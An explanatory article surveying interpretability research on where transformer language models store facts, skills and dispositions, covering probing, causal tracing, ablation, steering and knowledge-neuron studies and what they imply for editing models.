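# Where language models store facts, skills and dispositions, and what that means for editing them

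## What does it mean for a network to store something in a place?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. In the process, the model learns many facts, procedures such as arithmetic and translation, and habits of response such as declining to help with a crime. Nobody assigns any of these to a part of the network. Localization is the attempt to find where they ended up after training. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computations as well as its answers.

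To make a model forget how to culture a pathogen, or stop flattering its users, a developer has to change some of its parameters, and it seems natural to look first for the ones responsible. Whether the search helps is a disputed empirical question, partly because researchers use the word "stored" for several different findings. The tests need full access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small models. None of the language models in the experiments below has more than nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

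### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a series of components that read from and write to a shared channel. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Needle" may become "Need" and "le"). Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model discussed below, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers in a fixed order (32 in Alpaca-7B).

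A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. If h(ℓ) stands for the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

and the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

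The attention heads in a layer copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model makes its prediction at the word "of", and that position has no information about the Space Needle until a head copies it there. Alpaca-7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Researchers often describe this as a key-value memory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the long intermediate list as a key for which the second matrix returns a value. On this view, when the MLP receives a pattern that stands for the Space Needle,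 it returns properties of the Space Needle.

The matrices are weights, which stay fixed after training, whatever the user types. The vectors are activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. Anything a model carries from one conversation to the next without outside help must therefore be in the weights. Yet the four standard tests of localization measure or alter activations, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty with the word "stored".

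### Facts, skills and dispositions

In this literature, a fact is a link between a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Experimenters like facts because they can test whether a model has one by checking a single next token. A skill is a procedure that the model can apply to inputs it has not seen. Multi-step arithmetic is the usual example, because no memorized list could cover every sum a user might set, and the natural measure is accuracy on new problems. A disposition is a regular way of behaving across many inputs, such as refusing to help with violence whatever the topic or wording. There is often no single right answer to check for a disposition, so researchers measure how often the model behaves that way over many prompts.

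Facts, skills and dispositions overlap. Knowing a recipe is partly fact (the quantities, the oven temperature) and partly skill (scaling it for eleven people, rescuing a sauce that has split). Arithmetic is a skill, but it relies partly on memorized facts such as 7 × 8 = 56. Instructions for making a dangerous chemical involve a disposition as well. Which reagents to combine is a matter of fact, working out why a reaction failed takes skill, and whether the model will discuss either depends on its tendency to refuse. A developer who gets the model to stop answering may have changed only that tendency and left its knowledge of chemistry intact.

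### Storage, readability and control

Suppose someone reports that a model stores the location of the Space Needle in layer 10. This could mean that the weights of layer 10 hold the information (storage), that an observer can read the information from the activations at layer 10 (readability), or that changing something at layer 10 changes the answer (control).

A fact can be stored in one layer and read or controlled in another. Suppose the MLP in layer 6 of a hypothetical model turns "Space Needle" into "Seattle" and adds the result to the residual stream. Unless a later layer cancels it, the result is still in the stream at layer 10, where an observer can read it, although layer 10's weights contributed nothing. An experimenter who replaces the activation at layer 10 with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower may well get "Paris", which shows control at layer 10 even though the fact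 isn't stored there. Now suppose layer 8 holds a second copy of the fact. Layer 6 still stores it, but wiping layer 6 no longer changes the answer.

Philosophers who ask what a system represents face a similar choice between information and use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 essay on reading beliefs and other attitudes from AI systems, places causal tracing almost wholly on the side of use and probing on the side of information.

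### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents the truth of statements, an experimenter runs many true and false statements through it, saves the activation vector for each at some layer, and trains the probe to tell which vectors came from true statements. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new statements and repeats the process at other layers to see how accuracy changes with depth.

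High accuracy shows that the property is there to be read, unless the probe has constructed it from loosely related cues, as a flexible enough classifier can. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest adequate probe and a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If a probe scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy would mostly reflect its capacity to memorize.

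A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the information is present, because the information may be in a form the probe cannot extract. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a nonlinear probe recovered five families of factual concepts at layer 15 with scores above 0.7, while the linear measure was zero.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies a deeper difficulty, the disconnect between the probe and the original model. The probe is a separate classifier added afterwards, so its success doesn't show that any later layer uses the information it found. A residual stream that keeps nearly everything will contain much that no later layer uses.

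In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for one truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after telling the model to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions (here 16,384). They ranked the entries by how closely each lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to each. Only twelve entries were in the top hundred of both rankings, though chance would give less than one. Removing entries that ranked high in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random entries flipped 1%.

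The contrast is real but smaller than in the headline figures. When the researchers ranked the entries on half the data and tested them on the other half, the shared entries flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only entries 8.5%. The comparison also favored the shared entries, because the researchers had picked them partly for their estimated influence on the answer. Even so, a good probe can draw heavily on features that have little effect on what the model does.

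Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of image models trained to count objects, where swapping activations changed the model's count even though probes recovered little about it. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from activations at the objects' positions, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

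### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding activations that can restore a model's correct answer after its input has been corrupted. Meng and colleagues run the same model on the same prompt under three conditions. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually destroys the answer. The noise has a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. The restored run uses the same noise, but the experimenter puts back the saved clean activation at one token position and one layer, then lets the model compute the rest from there. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer produces a grid of scores.

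For a worked case, take a prompt that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use: "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with the subject noised. Assume that restoring one activation raises it to 0.400. That last number is an illustration and not a measurement. The fractional effect divides the probability recovered by the probability lost:

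(0.400 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.399 / 0.922 ≈ 0.43.

A score of 0 means that the restoration had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it brought the answer back completely. So restoring this activation alone would recover 43% of what the noise removed. This doesn't mean that 43% of the fact is stored there, because scores from different places need not add up to 1. Activations further along the same route carry the same information, so restoring any of them may bring back the answer.

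Experimenters who trace MLPs usually restore several neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a single layer adds so little that restoring it alone has hardly any effect. Hase and colleagues restored ten layers at a time for their Space Needle figure and five in their main experiments. Restoring more layers at once locates the effect less precisely. With a ten-layer window, a peak "at layer 15" of a thirty-layer model covers a third of the model's layers.

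A high score is good evidence that restoring the activation is enough to recover the answer when the subject is corrupted, but it is weaker evidence about which weights store the fact. A restored residual stream includes the contributions of every earlier layer, so the layer with the highest score may not be the one that supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs to get a more specific result, and traced factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers. They treated storage in the weights as a further hypothesis and tested it by editing, a step that Hase and colleagues later questioned. The method also needs a known right answer and an identifiable subject to corrupt, and it tests one fact at a time, so it is hard to apply to a tendency such as flattery.

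### Ablation

Ablation switches off a component or direction to see what the model loses. The experimenter runs the model intact, runs it again with the output of, say, one attention head replaced, and compares. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some unrelated prompt (resample ablation). To remove a direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

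h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w.

If removing a component makes the model fail at one task but not at others, the model needed that component for that task on the inputs tested. The comparison with other tasks matters because removing something basic from an early layer can hurt performance on almost every task.

Researchers who localize a behaviour usually claim that the chosen parts are both necessary and sufficient for it. Parts are sufficient if they reproduce the behaviour when the experimenter disables everything else. Barez and colleagues report that the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

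A small drop in performance after ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because other components can compensate for the missing one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, because changes in other components make up the remaining 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the drop would estimate the head's contribution at less than half its actual size.

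In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. The model recovered even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause because it randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards spare capacity.

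Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation in which nothing needs to switch on. Instead of deleting a signal they turned it down by degrees, in four models of seven to nine billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. Let λ be 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it favours neither answer, and −1 when it has its opposite value. The contribution E of a later component to the verdict then follows a straight line,

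E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later directions they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. These 52 act as counterweights. They pull against the signal in the undamaged model, and as the signal fades, so does the pull.

On this account, replacing a component's output with zeros, an average or a resampled output differs only in the strength of the intervention. Two laboratories could therefore ablate the same component by different methods and disagree about its importance without either having made a mistake. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not generalize, because the researchers studied a single task and chose directions with a visible link to words for truth and falsehood. The account also doesn't rule out true backups. An answer can survive an ablation because a component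 that opposes it weakens, or because the network holds an independent second copy of the fact, and a single ablation can't distinguish the two.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The experimenter collects two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, for instance requests that a model refuses and similar ones that it answers. The average activation for one set minus the average for the other gives a direction d. During generation the experimenter replaces the activation h at the chosen layer by

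h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. If the direction governs the behaviour, a positive α should push it one way and a negative α the other.

Steering can fail where probing succeeds. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a distinction from behavioural economics between gains and losses that exist only on paper and those that have been cashed in. They found a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B that separated the two kinds of prompt, including prompts written later by a different model. They then steered along it at five strengths while the model chose how much to bet. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and reversing the sign did not reverse the small average shift. The experiment tested only one layer of one model, so steering might work elsewhere. Steering also often disrupted the format of the answers, so some data were lost.

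Successful steering shows control over a model's output, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that it does not single out a direction. For small changes, adding v to an activation changes the output scores by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how each output score responds to each number in the activation. If J sends some other vector u to zero, then J(v + u) = Jv, so adding v + u gives the same output scores as adding v, to within this approximation.

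Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B are roughly consistent with the argument. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector made a negligible average difference to traits such as formality and politeness. But the random vectors had a length of one, so the test shows little if the steering vector was much longer. They also compared directions that two procedures produced for the same trait. In one case the two were largely opposite but had similar measured effects, which could also happen if neither had much effect.

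*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) finds that claims about location hold up no better than claims about direction. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then steered those heads to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this works much better than steering 16 heads chosen at random, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

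Wang and Veitch then asked what the best possible intervention at each site would achieve. The original steering vectors came from the same activation statistics as the choice of heads, so random heads may have done badly only because their vectors were poor. They therefore trained the intervention directly on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, while confining its effect to the heads being tested. The trained intervention did about as well at the 16 probe-selected heads as training the output matrices of every attention layer, and it often did just as well at random sets of 16 heads.

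Intervening on 16 heads might give an experimenter too much freedom, so the researchers sampled 24 heads and trained an intervention at each one alone. At five of the 24, intervening on that single head matched the result of the wider training. None of the five had scored well on the probe, and five separate heads cannot each be the one place where the model stores truthfulness.

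## Where does a model look up a fact?

Researchers have a fairly definite answer for simple facts. MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve information about the subject at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then carry the relevant part to the position where the model produces its answer. Three papers from 2020 to 2023 developed this account using models that are now old and small. Researchers repeated the experiments on newer models in 2025 and 2026, and the results mostly support the account, though researchers disagree about the Qwen family of models.

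### The MLP as a memory

The MLPs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and for some years nobody had a good description of what they did. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed one. Call the rows of the MLP's first matrix k₁, k₂ and so on up to kₘ, and the rows of its second matrix v₁ to vₘ. Leaving out constant terms, the output for an input vector x is then

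MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ.

Each k is a key, and the product x · k measures how well the input matches it. Each v is a value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. The function f is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If an MLP with ReLU has only three keys and an input scores 2, 0.5 and −1 against them, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₂.

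Any network made of two matrices with a simple function between them can be written this way, so describing an MLP as a memory is informative only if its keys and values mean something. To find out whether they do, the researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 keys per layer. For each of the 160 keys, they found the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least three of them.

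The students found at least one pattern for every key, and between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted at least one of these patterns. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. One key in layer 1, for instance, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of the patterns concerned meaning, and a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

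The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each one into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that came next in the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%), but the great majority of values still predicted some other word. The lower layers may use a different encoding, which this conversion to words can't decode.

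Single memories usually did not determine the output either. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every memory in it. The patterns were features of text, such as a phrase or a topic, rather than facts about named things. So the experiment supports the idea that MLPs match patterns and add associated content, but it gives no reason to expect one key for the Space Needle and one value for Seattle.

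The single-key version that Meng and colleagues use suits facts better. If k is the whole list of match scores, W the second matrix and v the value, then Wk ≈ v. One matrix can approximately satisfy this for many key-value pairs at once. In this version, the Space Needle corresponds to a pattern across thousands of numbers, and no single row of the matrix has to be about it. The row-by-row version is still used. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum but calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of it.

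### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

If MLPs retrieve facts, some of them should matter more than others when a model answers a factual question. Meng and colleagues looked for these MLPs by causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting a statement's subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

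Restoring the residual stream helped most at the final token in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising, since the model's output is computed from there. At the subject's last token, restoring the layer 15 vector alone recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of what the noise had removed.

The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final token. The MLP and attention figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers together, so comparing the 6.6 with the 8.7 does not show that MLPs account for three quarters of the effect.

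A high score in the middle layers could still mean that the vector merely passes through them. Meng and colleagues therefore restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while holding every MLP output at that token at its corrupted value. Restoration now did almost nothing in the lowest layers, but in higher layers it worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead caused no such drop in the lowest layers. A clean vector low in the network apparently helps because MLPs in later layers process it, and by the higher layers that processing is complete. This test is better evidence for a lookup in the middle MLPs than the peak at layer 15 is, because it distinguishes the layers that compute the result from those that only carry it.

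From these results, the researchers proposed that middle-layer MLPs take a representation of the subject and output its properties, that these outputs add up across layers, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the final token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. So even the original account assigned facts to a range of layers rather than assigning each fact to a single layer.

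### From subject to answer in three steps

Causal tracing shows where a clean activation helps, but not what the activation contains or how the model selects the one property needed to complete the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

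The process begins at "Music", the last token of the subject. In models of this kind a token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so at "Music" the model has no access to the words "is owned by" and can't look up only the owner. It can, however, add many properties of Beats Music to the vector at that position, one of which may be needed later. The paper calls this enrichment.

To measure enrichment, the researchers took the vector at the subject's last token in each layer, converted it to a ranking of words as if it came from the final layer, and kept the top 50. They measured what share of those words occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, far above its level at other positions in the prompt. For "Iron Man", the list from layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For "Chromecast", the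 list from layer 22 of GPT-J included "HDMI" and "Google".

Some of this information is already in the vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. But a subject's best-scoring token averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. The researchers then set the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero, did the same for attention, and found that the early MLPs were the main source of the rest of the information.

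The measure is loose because it counts any word that appears near the subject. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The MLPs seem to add loose associations with the subject more than distinct facts about it.

Meanwhile the model has to move the relation to the word "by", where it will make its prediction. To trace this, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They blocked it across nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. The probability fell by 35% to 45% when they blocked attention to the words outside the subject, and by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject's tokens. The effect of blocking the relation peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the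 subject, even in prompts that reversed the order of subject and relation.

So the vector at "by" comes to represent roughly that the next word should name an owner, before it receives much information about Beats Music. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at "by" then read from the enriched vector at "Music" and write "Apple" into the residual stream at the final position. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the model must have reached the rest in some other way.

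The three-step account describes the same route as Meng and colleagues do, but it differs on where the knowledge is stored. It gives more weight to MLPs in the lower layers, and it includes the finding that the extracting heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. If so, a head that writes "Apple" may be supplying part of the answer as well as copying it, and it is too simple to say that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them.

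### Gemma and Llama

Both studies used models from 2021 or earlier. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They compared the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention at the subject's last token, and found the largest gap in layers 3 to 10. Relative to network depth, this range includes the point where the effect peaked in GPT-2 XL.

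They also give a detailed example of the late site. They edited the weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compared its internal features before and after using a cross-layer transcoder, a learned substitute for the MLPs made of features that a person can inspect one by one. The features that disappeared were concentrated at the final token in layers 15 to 25, and one of them normally responds to text about the Louvre in Paris. New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, but the edit had changed the MLPs in layers 3 to 10, so their position isn't independent evidence of where facts are normally stored. The transcoder also fitted the edited model worse than the original, which makes the comparison less reliable.

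Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied Meta's Llama models, including one with 70 billion parameters, much larger than the others in this section. They trained linear probes to read properties of chemical elements from activations at the final token, and the probes did well from the middle layers onwards. But when they converted the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama to words, for the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", the answer "12" entered the top 50 only in much later layers. The middle layers seem to contain the number before the model has put it into a form that it can output.

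The probes could also recover a property that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Up to the middle layers, a probe could predict an element's group (its column in the periodic table) about as well from prompts about atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. After that, its accuracy on the atomic-number prompts fell sharply. This resembles the narrowing from many properties to one in the three-step account, but there it happens as attention copies information to the final token, whereas Lei and Cooper found extra properties at the final token itself. A simpler possibility is that the probe was detecting the element, which determines the group. It might succeed by detecting magnesium, for example, whether or not the model has retrieved magnesium's group.

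### Models that can see the whole sentence

A left-to-right model enriches the subject with everything at once because the question comes later in the text. Masked diffusion models don't have this constraint, since they learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text and let every position draw on every other. Such a model could use "is owned by" when processing "Music" and retrieve only the owner. If the early site is a by-product of reading from left to right, these models might well lack it.

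*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and in two autoregressive models of matching size and depth, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by MLPs in the early-to-middle layers, and a late site in the upper layers, where attention dominated. LLaDA is better evidence that diffusion models develop the early site themselves, because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream may have inherited its early site from Qwen2.5, since its developers started from that model's weights.

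The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Among the third of facts that each model was most confident about, restoration at the early site recovered up to 86% of the lost probability in Llama but only 31% in LLaDA, and up to 77% in Qwen but only 53% in Dream. The gap remained when the researchers compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, so differences in confidence don't explain it. They interpret the gap as a sign that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

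Two other methods support the location in both diffusion models. One switches off MLPs in ten-layer windows. The other estimates each MLP's influence from gradients, which measure how much the answer's probability responds to small changes in the MLP's output. Both methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. In three further pairs of models, five of the six models had their strongest effect at the subject's last token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters, where the effect peaked at the subject's first token.

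### Where attention seems to take over

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the standard account. They traced 100 correctly answered facts in each of 17 models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to models with 14 billion. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as expected. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, early attention layers also had a large effect, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter version attention stood out more than the MLPs.

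The same pattern appeared in models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen further on the outputs of its larger R1 model. When DeepSeek started from Llama instead, early attention showed no clear contribution. The pattern therefore seems to come from the base model and to survive later training.

The severing test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues selected the layers where the effect was most concentrated, held either their attention or their MLP outputs at the corrupted values, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

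| Model | Loss with attention severed | Loss with MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs matter most in every model. Attention has its smallest effect in the two models where it was thought to have taken over from them. The researchers concluded that the test understates attention's importance, because information can take another path when one attention layer is disabled.

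In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were still related to the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the count fell sharply mainly when early MLPs were removed. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention also caused a large drop. They take this to mean that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in early attention layers.

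The results also allow a less radical explanation, in which early attention identifies the subject and the MLPs still look up the fact. At "Needle", a model needs attention to bring in "Space" before it can recognise the Space Needle. Restoring the attention output would then give the MLPs a usable key, and setting it to zero would remove that key. Severing the MLPs would destroy the effect in either case, and it nearly did in the Qwen models.

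Choe and colleagues tested a related idea by repeating the tracing with single-token subjects, where there is nothing to join together. The difference between Qwen and the other families remained, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. A token attends to itself as well as to earlier tokens, so a clean attention output can carry the identity of even a single-token subject despite the noise.

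The size of the difference is also uncertain. The diffusion study, which traced nearly 700 facts in Qwen2.5-7B, found that early attention contributed there too, but less than the MLPs did. The division doesn't follow model families exactly either. Llama-3.2-3B performed worst when the researchers removed early attention, GPT-2 Large showed a marked attention effect, and the 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

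Choe and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs and didn't find one. Llama and Qwen, for example, use the same type of attention but mostly differ in where recall is concentrated. The total number of attention heads doesn't predict the pattern, since Qwen-based models with 336 and 1,920 heads both rely on early attention, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, relies on MLPs. MLP width and vocabulary size don't predict it either.

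### Looking in the weights

Choe and colleagues' three tests all alter activations, so they cannot show whether Qwen's attention weights contain facts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) examines weights directly, in GPT-2 Small. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple pieces, trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible for any given input. The paper applies this method to two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

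In the first layer's MLP, two pieces were active only for parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only for "Woods". Removing an athlete's directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, the full effect required removing a direction at both tokens. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods, so the removal had broken the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse link.

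The first of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers comes well before the middle layers that Meng and colleagues proposed, and is closer to the early MLPs of the three-step account. But the decomposition covers only two facts in a very small model. A direction in the first layer might also only mark "Woods" as the name of a particular person, information that later layers would need to retrieve golf.

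## Is a single fact kept in one place?

Most of the layer numbers in the tracing studies are averages over hundreds of facts. An average peak at layer 15 could mean that each fact has its own layer somewhere near 15, or that every fact depends on a wide band of layers. To tell these apart, researchers have traced facts one at a time. In most of these experiments, a single fact depends on several layers, and the components that matter change with the wording of the question. The main evidence that a fact is kept in one place comes from single neurons that seem to identify a well-known person or place.

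### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the most precise claim about where a fact is stored. They studied BERT, a 12-layer Google model that fills in blanks. A neuron here is one number in an MLP's long intermediate list, together with the key that sets it and the value it adds. BERT has 3,072 neurons of this kind in each layer. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they raised one neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded. The total is roughly how much that probability would fall if only that neuron were set to zero. They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them.

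This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Pairs of facts with different relations shared almost no neurons.

The number of neurons is small partly because of how the researchers selected them. For each relation, they adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five neurons. They also discarded neurons that mattered for only some wordings, because they assumed that a fact uses the same neurons however the question is worded.

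Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replied in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* by applying the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, though they hadn't used those words to find it. By the original study's standard, grammatical number has as precise a location as a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

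Yet silencing these neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of word. In the most affected test, the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the grammatical word fell from 100% to 94.8%. The plural neuron also influenced "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often appears with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge of either grammar or facts.

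They also argue that knowledge of a fact should hold when a word is replaced by a synonym or the statement is reversed. Using the weight-editing method that Meng and colleagues developed, they made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they edited the model to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

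The method finds similar neurons for grammar, which is a good reason not to treat a high score as a sign of a stored fact. But this doesn't show that MLPs hold no facts, because the same layers could hold both facts and grammar. The reversal test depends on what counts as a single fact, since a model may store the two directions separately, as GPT-2 Small seems to do with Tiger Woods and golf.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the original search in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small and found much the same neurons for every fact. Eight of them ranked near the top for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If the neurons held the fact, setting each prompt's top 20 to zero should have lowered the probability of the right answer, but it raised it by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons regulate an answer that has already arrived through attention. However, the three-step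 account of recall doesn't place the lookup in the last layer, and BERT may work differently, so this result is more a warning about the search method than evidence about where models store facts in general.

### The same fact in other words

If a fact has a fixed set of neurons, different wordings of the question should lead to the same set. To test this, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, took the number of neurons that their search found for at least two wordings of a fact and divided it by the number found for at least one. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts fell below their cutoff for consistency under all three search methods. Even among the facts they classed as consistent, fewer than a fifth of the neurons recurred on average.

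A noisy search could also produce low overlap, so the researchers erased the neurons found for one wording and measured how well the erasure carried over to other wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In LLaMA3-8B, the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones, which suggests that the low overlap isn't only measurement error.

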